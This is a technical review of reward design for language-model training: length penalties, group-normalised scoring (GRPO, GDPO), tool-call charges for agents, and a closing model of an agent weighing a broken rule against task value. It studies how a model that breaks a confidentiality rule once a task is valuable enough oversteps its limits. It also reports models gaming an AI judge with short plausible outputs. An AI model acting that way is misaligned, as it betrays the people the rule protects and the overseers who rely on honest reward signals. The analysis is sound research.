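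A designer can avoid both cases by discarding every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, as Xie and colleagues did in a separate experiment. They said these groups carry no signal, which is true when the reward depends only on correctness. When the reward also includes a length penalty, these groups carry a strong signal that does not depend on λ.

### Two goals met for the price of one

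Dividing by the group's spread can also hide how many goals an answer met. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the spread also doubles, so the scores don't change. If the rewards are for correctness and brevity, training therefore gives an answer that is correct and brief no more credit than one that is only correct.

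Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, as Girgis and colleagues did with reward and cost. An answer that earns one reward now scores 0.71, and an answer that earns both scores 1.41. GDPO then rescales the scores across the whole batch of questions, so their size stays steady however many rewards there are.

The designer's weights regain their influence because they multiply the separate scores before this last step. When every answer in a group is correct, correctness adds nothing and length adds its score times its weight. Halving the length weight then halves the pressure on length relative to other questions, whereas under GRPO it would have changed nothing.

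The plain-language summary of *GDPO* gives a different example, where an accurate but long answer and a brief but wrong one get the same score. In a group of just those two answers, normalising the rewards separately doesn't break the tie if the weights are equal, because each answer gains 0.71 on one reward and loses 0.71 on the other. But if the weight on brevity is lowered from 1 to 0.99, GRPO gives the accurate answer a score of 0.71, while GDPO gives it 0.007 before the last step.

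Liu and colleagues tested both methods on competition mathematics. They trained three models for 500 steps with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
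| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

Across five tests and three models, GDPO always exceeded the limit less often than GRPO, and it was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons. On AIME, its 6.3-point gain over GRPO for the smallest model is sizeable. The other gains, of 2 or 3 points, are less convincing because AIME has only 30 problems, so they amount to less than one problem. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method than before, though accuracy on the other tests often rose.

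Moderately lowering the weight on the length reward had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped.

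A simpler fix is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. This restores λ exactly, and some developers do it for other reasons. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on a task with one reward for correct tool use and another for correct formatting, none of the model's answers had the right format, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

### A charge that ignores difficulty

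Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame the failures of length penalties on two faults in how GRPO compares answers. They analyse a reward of 1 − λL for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (They write γ for λ.)

They call one fault the dilution of the length baseline. A correct answer's length ought to be compared with that of other correct answers. But wrong answers count as zero in the group's average, and this pulls the standard of comparison down. If n of G answers are correct and their average length is M, a correct answer of length L scores, before the division by the spread,

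(1 − n/G) − λ(L − (n/G)M)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and those two average 1,000 tokens. The formula compares each of them with 250 tokens, so a correct answer of 900 tokens counts as 650 tokens too long, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer.

The shift is the same for every correct answer in the group, so it doesn't change which of them training prefers. It does shrink the advantage of being right, but the division that Peng and colleagues leave out of the derivation mostly restores that advantage. It restores it completely if the correct answers all have the same length and λL is below 1. When λL is above 1, a correct answer scores less than a wrong one. At λ = 0.0001, that would happen to any correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens.

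The other fault is that a fixed λ penalizes correct answers more on hard problems, where they need to be longer and are harder to get. Peng and colleagues argue that a λ low enough for hard problems will be too lenient on easy ones.

Their method, DDCA, scores correctness and length separately. It compares the length of a correct answer only with other correct answers to the same question, and multiplies the result by the share of attempts that were correct. When a quarter of the attempts succeed, length counts a quarter as much as when all of them do. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, with these results on an easy test and a hard one:

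| Training | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| GRPO with a fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The fixed penalty was harsh on easy problems. It removed three quarters of the tokens on GSM8K and made the model less accurate than before training, while accuracy on AIME rose slightly. A second model, which had already had more reinforcement learning, dropped from 1,700 tokens to 224 on GSM8K and lost almost 10 points of accuracy. The cancellation of λ would produce this pattern, because it puts the full pressure to shorten answers on questions that the model always gets right. The evidence is indirect, since GSM8K problems were not in the training set.

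Peng and colleagues also tested a version of DDCA that compared correct answers with both correct and wrong ones. This version produced longer answers, averaging 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248 on an easier test and 11,111 instead of 9,616 on AIME. If dilution made the penalty too harsh, the answers should have been shorter. Comparing correct answers only with one another evidently helps to shorten them, but not for the reason the derivation suggests.

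### Penalties that work at first

A short training run can make a length penalty look better than it is. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks and purchases. It has to run on a phone, which has limited computing power for long reasoning. The developers scored the model on the quality of its predicted search and subtracted a length penalty at the same fixed rate for every input. Early in this training, quality rose from 65.5% to 72.8% while the median reasoning length fell from 52 tokens to 6. With more training, the reasoning disappeared and quality fell to 64.8%.

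The searches were still well worded, scoring 0.81 for wording on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on quality alone. But they scored 0.39 on whether the shopper's behaviour supported them, compared with 0.76 for the quality-only model. Short, popular searches look plausible even when the shopper has no reason to make them.

The team then changed the reward in stages. Each of the last four rows in the table builds on the reward in the row above it, with training restarted from the same initial model.

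| Reward | Quality | Serious failures | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| Quality minus a charge for all reasoning | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Charge only good answers, and only above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| Set a separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| Adjust λ during training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
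| Multiply quality by a discount for length | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

The system sets a separate budget for each input from the model's own attempts. Among the answers that pass a quality threshold, it picks a length near the short end and penalizes only reasoning beyond it. If fewer than two answers pass, it ignores length. The model gains nothing by going below the budget, so it has no incentive to drop the reasoning altogether.

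In the last row, the reward is the quality score multiplied by exp(−λ × excess), where the excess is the fraction by which the reasoning exceeds its budget. At λ = 0.2, an answer with a quality score of 0.8 and reasoning 50% over budget earns a reward of 0.72. The system also weakens the discount whenever the full discount would place a clearly worse answer above a better one.

The results support penalising reasoning selectively, but the team tried only one kind of penalty on all reasoning, and a smaller λ might have done less harm. The setup that restored quality combined a quality threshold with a budget, so the results don't show which mattered more. The AI judge helped both to supply the reward and to measure quality, which leaves some room for over-optimisation.

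In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. The reward was correctness minus the answer's length divided by 6,144 tokens, the maximum length allowed. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy therefore offset about 61 extra tokens per answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers at first became shorter and stayed accurate. Their average length then started to rise, even though the reward still penalised longer answers.

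Correct answers were still getting shorter. The growth came from wrong ones, many of which never reached a final answer. He and colleagues suspect that constant pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. The proof that a higher λ never raises the cost of the optimum doesn't rule this out, because the model was moving away from the optimum, since a wrong answer that runs to the length limit scores −1, the lowest possible reward.

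The 1.7-billion-parameter model failed differently. After about 35 steps, its answers suddenly became very short, and even those that gave a definite result were correct much less often. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed largely stable under the same reward. So a λ that works for one model may cause a smaller one to fail, and a developer who stopped checking after the first few dozen steps could miss the failure.

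### Comparing the repairs

Most proposed fixes make the penalty depend on something besides length. The table lists four of them. One, from *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), penalizes individual reasoning steps. Rows can't be compared with one another because the models and tests differ, but within each row only the fix changes.

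| Repair | Tested by | Model and test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward brevity only in correct answers | Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, AIME | 53.1%, 0.2% over 4,000 tokens | 57.7%, 12.3% over 4,000 tokens |
| Scale the charge by the success rate | Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Charge unhelpful steps more | Li and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B, five tests | 53.4%, 4,676 tokens | 53.4%, 3,486 tokens |
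| Let each question decide whether longer is better | He and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, four tests | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens (no length term) | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers prevents a short wrong answer from scoring as well as a long correct one. When the two rewards are separate, both answers earn 1. With the condition, the wrong answer earns 0, the long correct answer 1 and the short correct answer 2. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only this reward combined with GDPO left the 7-billion-parameter model more accurate on AIME than before training. Under GRPO with the same condition, 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit and accuracy reached only 53.3%. The brevity reward's weight also became easier to use, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the number of long answers.

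The designer still has to choose λ with care. For their main method, which replaces predictable stretches of reasoning with compressed internal codes, Xie and colleagues used a reward of 1 − 0.01L for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally long, the original Llama model from the start of this section would earn 0.12 on GSM8K under this reward, and the shortened version 0.25. This reward would therefore favour the damaged model even more clearly than the old reward did. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the original would earn more, 0.33 to 0.30.

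Scaling the length penalty by difficulty has had mixed results. Peng et al.'s gain of 4.6 points on AIME amounts to little more than one extra problem solved. When they varied the weight on length in another test, DDCA scored between 23.1% and 24.9%, so part of the gain may be chance. He et al. compared two other methods that adjust for difficulty, ALP and DAST, with training on correctness alone. Averaged over four tests, ALP was 0.2 to 1.1 points more accurate, depending on model size. DAST was less accurate at all three sizes, by more than 10 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and its answers were longer.

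They think the premise is wrong. They sampled 64 answers to each of many questions and found that accuracy hardly varied with length on questions the model nearly always or almost never got right. On questions it got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer answers. Extra tokens therefore help little on the hardest questions, which are the ones that difficulty scaling protects.

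Their own method, CARE, sorts 16 answers to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. Training penalises length on that question if the shorter answers are right more often, and rewards it if the longer ones are. If the halves tie, there is no length term. They always tie when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so CARE has no length term in the groups where λ would cancel.

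CARE itself accounts for only a small part of the shortening that He and colleagues report. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers fell by about 37% with CARE, from 11,078 tokens to 6,907, but training on correctness alone brought them down to 7,767, probably because answers longer than 6,144 tokens could earn no reward in training.

Li and colleagues looked inside the answer instead. They split the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, measured how likely the model was to give the correct answer. A step that raises this probability has made progress. Their method, SWAP, takes the median length of the correct answers to the same question as its target and charges

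λ × (length − target) / target

for going over it. With a target of 2,000 tokens and λ = 1, an answer of 3,000 tokens incurs a total charge of 0.5. The steps that made least progress bear most of it. Length affects training only when the answer is correct.

SWAP shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 64.3%, from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, and raised its average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Most of the accuracy gain didn't depend on the charge, since a version that rewarded progress without charging for length reached 52.5% with 5,726 tokens. Spreading the charge evenly over the steps gave the same average accuracy as SWAP, but SWAP's step weights made the answers about a quarter shorter.

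### Weights that change during training

A model may learn one goal long before another, which is a reason to change the weights during training. He, Bi and colleagues point out that once nearly every answer earns a given reward, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, which GDPO magnifies. In their example with four answers, fluctuations of 0.05 in a reward the model has nearly mastered become scores of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 that a real difference in the other reward produces.

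SAW recalculates the weights for every batch, in proportion to each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. A reward that all the answers earn about equally gets little weight. On a tool-use test, SAW improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether SAW was combined with GRPO or GDPO. GDPO wasn't always better than GRPO. Without the changing weights, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with GDPO and 36.3% with GRPO. These rewards were for correctness and format, so the result may not carry over to length, where a designer might want to keep rewarding brevity strongly after the model has learned to be brief.

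A Lagrange multiplier instead adjusts λ to hold a cost at a target. In the shopping model, this gave half a point more quality and 4 fewer tokens than a fixed λ. Xie and colleagues got a clearer result with a model that chooses, at each point in its reasoning, whether to write out a token or compress two or three steps into a single code. They penalised the model by λ times the share of its reasoning written out in full, and raised λ whenever less than 73% of the reasoning was compressed. λ started at 0 and settled near 0.9. The model answered 77.1% of school mathematics problems correctly with 15.5 tokens of reasoning, while a model trained on accuracy alone needed 29.7 tokens to reach 77.3%. The model trained on accuracy alone had almost stopped compressing, because nothing in its reward favoured it.

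### Where a simple penalty was enough

Some simple penalties have worked well. One alternative that Li and colleagues tested was a fixed penalty for every step, regardless of what the step achieved or how hard the question was. It cut the average answer by 77%, from 9,775 tokens to 2,250. Average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.1%, probably because training still rewarded progress and correct answers. Accuracy improved on three of the five tests, by almost 8 points on a set of olympiad problems, but fell by 1.5 and 2.9 points on the two years of AIME problems.

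A simple length limit can also reduce token use. Peng and colleagues included ThinkPrune, an earlier method that gives no reward to answers over a set length, in their comparison. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used 31% fewer tokens than before training and was more accurate on all four tests, though training on correctness alone made it even more accurate on three of them. With this method, the designer sets a limit in tokens instead of choosing λ.

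Whether the fixed penalty per step is good enough depends on how many extra tokens a developer would accept for more accuracy. SWAP was 4.3 points more accurate but used 1,236 more tokens per answer, or about 290 for each extra point. A developer who would accept fewer than 290 extra tokens per point should prefer the simpler method, and the reward in the Llama experiment set that limit at two.

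## Agents charged for every tool call

Many language models now work as agents that search the web or run short programs before they answer. Developers often charge them for each tool call, as they do for reasoning tokens, but the price of the call itself is only part of the cost. A search result stays in the text the model is working from, and the model processes that text again on every later turn. If each call returns 1,500 tokens, n calls lead to 1,500 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens of reading. Eight calls therefore mean 54,000 tokens, and four calls only 15,000. (Many systems store their earlier processing, which makes rereading cheaper but not free.)

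In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured tool use on GAIA, a set of questions that require agents to search, read files and run code. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model made an average of 8.3 tool calls per attempt. These calls returned an average of 13,100 tokens per attempt, out of 104,400 that the model processed in total, including its instructions and its own messages.

They also had another model review every call in 221 recorded attempts by this model and a 27-billion-parameter one. It judged that the agents could have dropped 68% of the calls, or merged them with a neighbouring call, and still had the evidence for their answers. In one attempt, only 5 of 20 calls made progress. A link to the World Bank table that the agent needed appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls. No agent could expect to save all 68%, because the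 reviewing model had hindsight, and an agent can't know that a search will find nothing until it has run it.

Counting calls also doesn't show which kind of waste does the most harm. Among the attempts with removable calls, 91% contained calls that added nothing new, and 42% of those ended in a wrong answer. Ignored clues appeared in only 42% of attempts, but 74% of those failed.

### Two charges, two outcomes

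Training on correctness alone encourages extra calls, because a call with no penalty raises the expected reward if it improves accuracy even slightly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.2 to 6.8 Python calls per competition mathematics problem. The researchers then continued training with a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per call for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer, regardless of the number of calls. Under this rule, a first call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to at least 51.3%.

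During training, tool calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77. On three mathematics tests, they fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while average accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 50.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. But in a comparison of group sizes and sampling settings, agents still made 4.7 to 5.1 calls, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because Zeng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the same reward.

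Ye and colleagues got a very different outcome with OTC-PO, a 2025 method that gives correct answers more reward when they use fewer tool calls. When they trained the 27-billion-parameter model this way, its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. A longer run also ended with no calls, and the agent's success rate in training fell. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse.

Both rewards give credit for saving calls only when the answer is correct, so this rule can't explain the difference. The tasks differed in how much the model needed its tools, because a model can often do a calculation without Python but can't work out a fact it has never seen. On school mathematics, the charged 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with only 0.3 calls per problem. The difference in tasks may explain why fewer calls did little harm there, but not why the other agent stopped calling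 altogether.

A more worrying possibility is that Zeng and colleagues tested their models too early to see a collapse. They tested at step 200, and the collapse in the other experiment came after step 300. Steps in the two experiments aren't the same size, but a longer run with the 0.05 charge might have collapsed too.

Their algorithm also discards groups in which every attempt is correct. Otherwise, as with length penalties, group-relative training would push towards fewer calls in those groups just as strongly with a small penalty as with a large one. Finally, Zeng and colleagues kept the penalty at 0.05 throughout, while OTC-PO's standard changed as the agent did. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

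### A yardstick that moves

OTC-PO compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the fewest the agent has used in any correct attempt at the same question. If three correct attempts used 3, 5 and 6 calls, that minimum is 3. If the agent later guesses correctly without any calls, the minimum drops to 0, and an attempt with 3 calls now counts as wasteful. As the agent makes fewer calls, it guesses more often, and some guesses are right. Once every attempt makes no calls, training has no examples of a search helping, so it can't teach the agent to search again.

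Other methods use similar yardsticks. *SlimSearcher* (2026) compares each attempt's number of calls with the fewest in any successful attempt in the current batch. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the question so far in training, so their yardstick can only fall. They argue that this keeps training stable because new records become rare. Their agents, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, settled at around one call instead of none, so a moving yardstick doesn't always cause collapse. Under this rule, however, a single lucky guess made without tools permanently sets a question's yardstick to zero.

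A simpler penalty can also discourage useful calls. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a reward that loses a tenth of its value if the agent uses any tool, and warns that such penalties can make agents "tool-shy". In another of its experiments, rewarding the search process itself led the agent to search on almost every question. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards calls because hard searches may need many differently worded queries. Each call adds 0.5% to the reward for a correct answer, up to 15%, and nothing to the reward for a wrong one. Whether to penalize or reward calls therefore depends on whether the agent currently searches too much or too little.

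### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues replaced the shifting baseline with a budget of tool calls for each task, set before training. An AI judge estimated the budget by reducing a recorded successful attempt to its essential steps, and a further check raised any budget that looked unreachable. For the 300 training tasks, the recorded attempts took 7 to 12 calls and the budgets were 3 to 5. A poor estimate changes how strongly the reward favours fewer calls, but the budget doesn't shrink as the agent improves.

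The judge also listed the evidence that each task required. If B is the budget, an attempt's cost is

u = (calls + repeated calls)/B + share of evidence not found

so a repeated call counts twice. The reward is a product:

V × [1 + k tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, V is b times the share of the evidence that the agent found. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so with k = 0.5 the bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The paper uses λ for k, but k limits the effect of efficiency and is not a penalty for each call. The table shows some rewards for a task with a budget of 4, taking γ = 1 and b = 0.3.

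| Attempt | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct guess, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 calls, all evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, half the evidence | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 |

A lucky guess costs as much as spending the whole budget, so it no longer beats every attempt that searched.

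Partial credit for wrong answers creates a risk that an efficient failure will outscore a wasteful success. A failure earns most when it finds all the evidence at almost no cost, which gives less than b(1 + k). A success always earns more than 1 − k. Every failure therefore scores below every success if

b(1 + k) ≤ 1 − k, or b ≤ (1 − k)/(1 + k)

With k = 0.5, b can be at most 1/3. Ye and colleagues set b no higher than 0.3, which keeps failures below 0.45 and successes above 0.5.

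They chose a product because subtracting a charge for each call from the reward doesn't guarantee this order. Subtraction can still preserve the order if the designer limits the total charge. Zeng and colleagues allowed at most 16 calls, so a correct answer never scored below 0.2, above the −1 for a wrong one.

Ranking every success above every failure also doesn't stop an agent from giving up some successes to save calls. Suppose it can guess without searching and be right 45% of the time, or use twice its budget, find all the evidence and be right 50% of the time. With the table's settings, guessing earns an average reward of 0.45. Searching earns 0.40, of which 0.31 comes from correct answers and 0.09 from wrong ones.

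Ye and colleagues also added the recorded successful attempt to each group so that training would not get stuck at zero calls. If the agent's own attempts all fail without searching, the recorded one raises the group's average reward, so training discourages those failures.

A budget can also help when the reward is an ordinary sum. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) subtracted a small penalty only for calls beyond one and a half times the number a task needs, so a four-call task allowed six. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on a test of multi-step tool use, compared with 25.0% without the penalty and 22.4% with a penalty on every call beyond the number needed. On simulated customer service, the scores were 28.6%, 28.5% and 25.5%, in the same order. On both tests, a penalty that left no room for exploration was worse than no penalty.

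*AdaTIR* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to a task's difficulty. It reports 44% fewer calls and a 6.6-point gain on a competition mathematics test, though that gain is only two of the test's 30 problems.

### Effort settings and model size

Users differ in how many calls they would accept for a better answer, so CARE-PO lets them choose low or high effort in the prompt. The low setting uses a larger γ. Near the budget, one more call lowers the bracket by about kγ/B, so the penalty per call is larger at low effort and smaller on a task with a larger budget. During training, each group mixes attempts at different settings, and a single model learns both. The table gives the share of GAIA questions solved and the average number of calls. For the largest model, the OTC-PO figures come from before its collapse.

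| Parameters | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

CARE-PO reduced tool calls at every model size and usually solved more questions. The effort setting controlled the number of calls, but high effort improved success over low effort only at 9 billion parameters. At 27 billion, low effort made fewer calls and succeeded more often.

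Much of the saving came from stopping attempts that were likely to fail. For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, 58.5% of the saving came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit, almost all of which had failed. But the judge classed 21% of the calls that training removed as necessary.

That matters more on questions with few unnecessary calls to remove. On four other tests, mostly of questions that need two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model solved fewer questions at both high and low effort. On one test, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and to 63.2% at low effort. At this size, OTC-PO did better than either setting on all four tests, by Ye and colleagues' own combined measure of success and calls. The 27-billion-parameter model's success didn't change significantly, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved significantly on three tests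 at high effort. The 9-billion-parameter model had cut its calls the most, to 23% of their original number at low effort.

None of the CARE-PO models collapsed, even when Ye and colleagues trained the largest for 1,000 steps. The researchers didn't isolate which part of the method prevented collapse. When they left missing evidence out of the cost for the 9-billion-parameter model, the agent made slightly more calls. But OTC-PO hadn't collapsed at that size either, so this result is weak evidence about the largest model.

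### Charging only after the model shows competence

A tool can be essential for one user and useless for another. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) gave questions in 22 languages and a translation tool to a 4-billion-parameter model that reads French well but struggles with languages such as Hausa and Quechua. They compared a gated charge with a flat charge per call and with OTC. The gated charge applies only when at least six of eight attempts at a question are correct without the tool. It then shifts reward from correct attempts with more calls to those with fewer.

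The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, followed by tool use as a share of the two calls allowed.

| Training | Widely used languages | Less-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3%, 0% | 49.3%, 1% |
| Free translation | 82.3%, 77% | 76.0%, 66% |
| Flat charge | 82.0%, 0% | 48.7%, 1% |
| OTC | 82.7%, 0% | 50.2%, 2% |
| Gated charge | 80.7%, 20% | 74.5%, 48% |

The gated charge kept nearly all the benefit of translation where the model needed it. It lowered scores by a point or two in the widely used languages, where the other charges almost eliminated translation.

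Jayarao and colleagues blame lucky guesses for the other methods' failure. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a four-option question skip the translation tool and guess. At least one guess is right 87% of the time, so a method that rewards the correct answer with the fewest tool calls usually ends up discouraging translation. The gate opens only if six or more of the guesses are right, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If the model understands the language and gets 90% right without translation, the gate opens 85% of the time.

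Even after a flat charge of 0.1 per call, translating freely would have earned about 0.63 per question in the less-resourced languages, compared with 0.48 for the agent that trained under the charge. Translating was still the better policy, but the agent didn't learn it. The model rarely used the tool at the start, and the charge may have discouraged it before it learned how much translation helped. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns about strong penalties early in training. Changing the weight from 0.05 to 0.3 made little difference.

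The gate needs six correct attempts without the tool, so it would almost never open for an agent that already calls the tool every time. It worked here on a model that hardly translated at first. The threshold also matters, because a threshold of four still suppressed translation in the languages that needed it.

### Ranking attempts instead of weighting them

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the role of weights by ranking attempts. Their method first trains with a weighted sum whose scale changes as the agent finds new trade-offs. It then sorts the attempts at each question into ranks by Pareto dominance. The top rank contains every attempt that no other dominates, the next contains those dominated only by top-ranked attempts, and so on. An attempt in a better rank never scores below one in a worse rank.

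A correct answer and a wrong one can share the top rank. Suppose the fewest tool calls used in any successful attempt so far is one. In a new group, a correct attempt uses three calls and a wrong attempt uses one. The first is better on correctness and the second on efficiency, so neither dominates. The method breaks such ties with a weighted sum. If the efficiency score falls to about 0.37 after two extra calls, weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on efficiency give the correct attempt 0.75 and the wrong one 0.40. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the wrong attempt scores higher, 0.80 to 0.49.

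The weights also mattered in training. On a mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% with 0.9 calls when the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, and 71.5% with 0.6 calls when they were 0.2 and 0.8. Results changed little between those extremes. Ranking seemed to help, since replacing it with ordinary group scores lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0%. An OTC-trained model scored 74.0% with 1.3 calls. Pareto ranking therefore makes the exact weight less important, but the designer still has to choose one.

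### Prices fitted to human comparisons

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, asked people which of two agents had been more efficient. The agents booked rides in Chinese for simulated users, and both had to succeed at the same task. The researchers counted only effort beyond what human helpers typically needed for that task. They separated extra tool calls from extra turns, meaning additional messages to the user, and fitted a price for each with the Bradley–Terry model:

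cost = 0.1235 × extra calls + 0.2448 × extra turns

An extra turn therefore counts against an agent about twice as much as an extra call, though the 90% interval for that ratio is 1.4 to 3.0. If two agents differ only by one call, the model predicts that people will prefer the one with fewer calls 53% of the time. For a difference of one turn, the prediction is 56%.

Han and colleagues penalize agents for extra tool calls and turns. A failure scores 0, and a success starts at 1. Each extra call multiplies the score by about 0.88 and each extra turn by about 0.78, so a success with two extra calls and one extra turn scores about 0.61. Among 24 models, the one with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on this score.

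The fitted penalties predicted 79% of people's choices on new tasks. They were right 91% of the time when the number of turns differed, but did no better than chance when only the number of calls differed. In those cases, people preferred the agent with more calls exactly half the time. A second person made the same choice in 78% of such pairs, so the even split wasn't just disagreement about what counts as efficient. People could apparently tell a useful check from a wasted search, while a count of calls includes both without distinction.

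People also never compared a failed booking with a slow successful one, so their answers don't show how many extra calls a higher chance of success is worth, which is the most important trade-off for training an agent. The score sets that trade-off anyway by giving failures a 0 and multiplying the discounts. As a result, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with no extra effort scores the same as one that makes one extra call per task and succeeds 79% of the time.

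## A rule of conduct when the task becomes more valuable

An extra tool call is worth making if it improves the answer enough, but many rules of conduct are meant to hold no matter how valuable the task becomes. For example, an office assistant that must never send a confidential file to an outsider should refuse however urgent the request is. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between breaking a rule to complete its task and keeping the rule but leaving the task undone.

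### From scores to probabilities

Let P be the value of completing the task and C the seriousness of the breach. Breaking the rule then scores P − λC, and keeping it scores 0. The thermostat always took the option with the higher score. This agent breaks the rule with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(P − λC)))

where a sets how closely its choices follow the scores. At P = λC the probability is exactly one half. (Brennan and colleagues write separate weights for P and C, which are a and aλ here.)

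They invented 144 situations, with P and C each running from 0.25 to 3. People sometimes reward a breach when C is below 2, and do so more often when the task is worth more, but they never reward one when C is 2 or above. The weights that best fit this pattern are a = 2.18 and λ = 1.37. The table uses these weights with C = 2.5.

| Value of the task (P) | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
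| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 99.6% |

The agent breaks the rule more often than not once the task is worth more than λC, or about 3.4, because a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. Doubling λ only raises this threshold to 6.8, and it makes the agent too strict elsewhere. At P = 1.5 and C = 1, people reward a breach 73% of the time. The fitted agent commits one 57% of the time, but only 6% of the time with λ doubled. If the task is given no weight, its value can no longer outweigh the penalty, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

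A designer who can cap the task's value can set a penalty above the cap, and strict priorities avoid the problem. The argument also assumes one λ for every situation. As Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, a reward model fitted to human comparisons can learn a different trade-off for each situation, so training on a single number need not have this flaw.

### Learning the trade-off by counting

Their alternative keeps a separate record for each situation. If the agent has met a situation n times, and people rewarded a breach k of those times, it breaks the rule with probability

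(1 + k)/(2 + n)

After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded a breach, the probability that they will reward one in the next encounter is 1/141, or 0.7%. The task's value doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it within a familiar situation doesn't change this probability. Brennan and colleagues call this process *socialization* when people supply the rewards.

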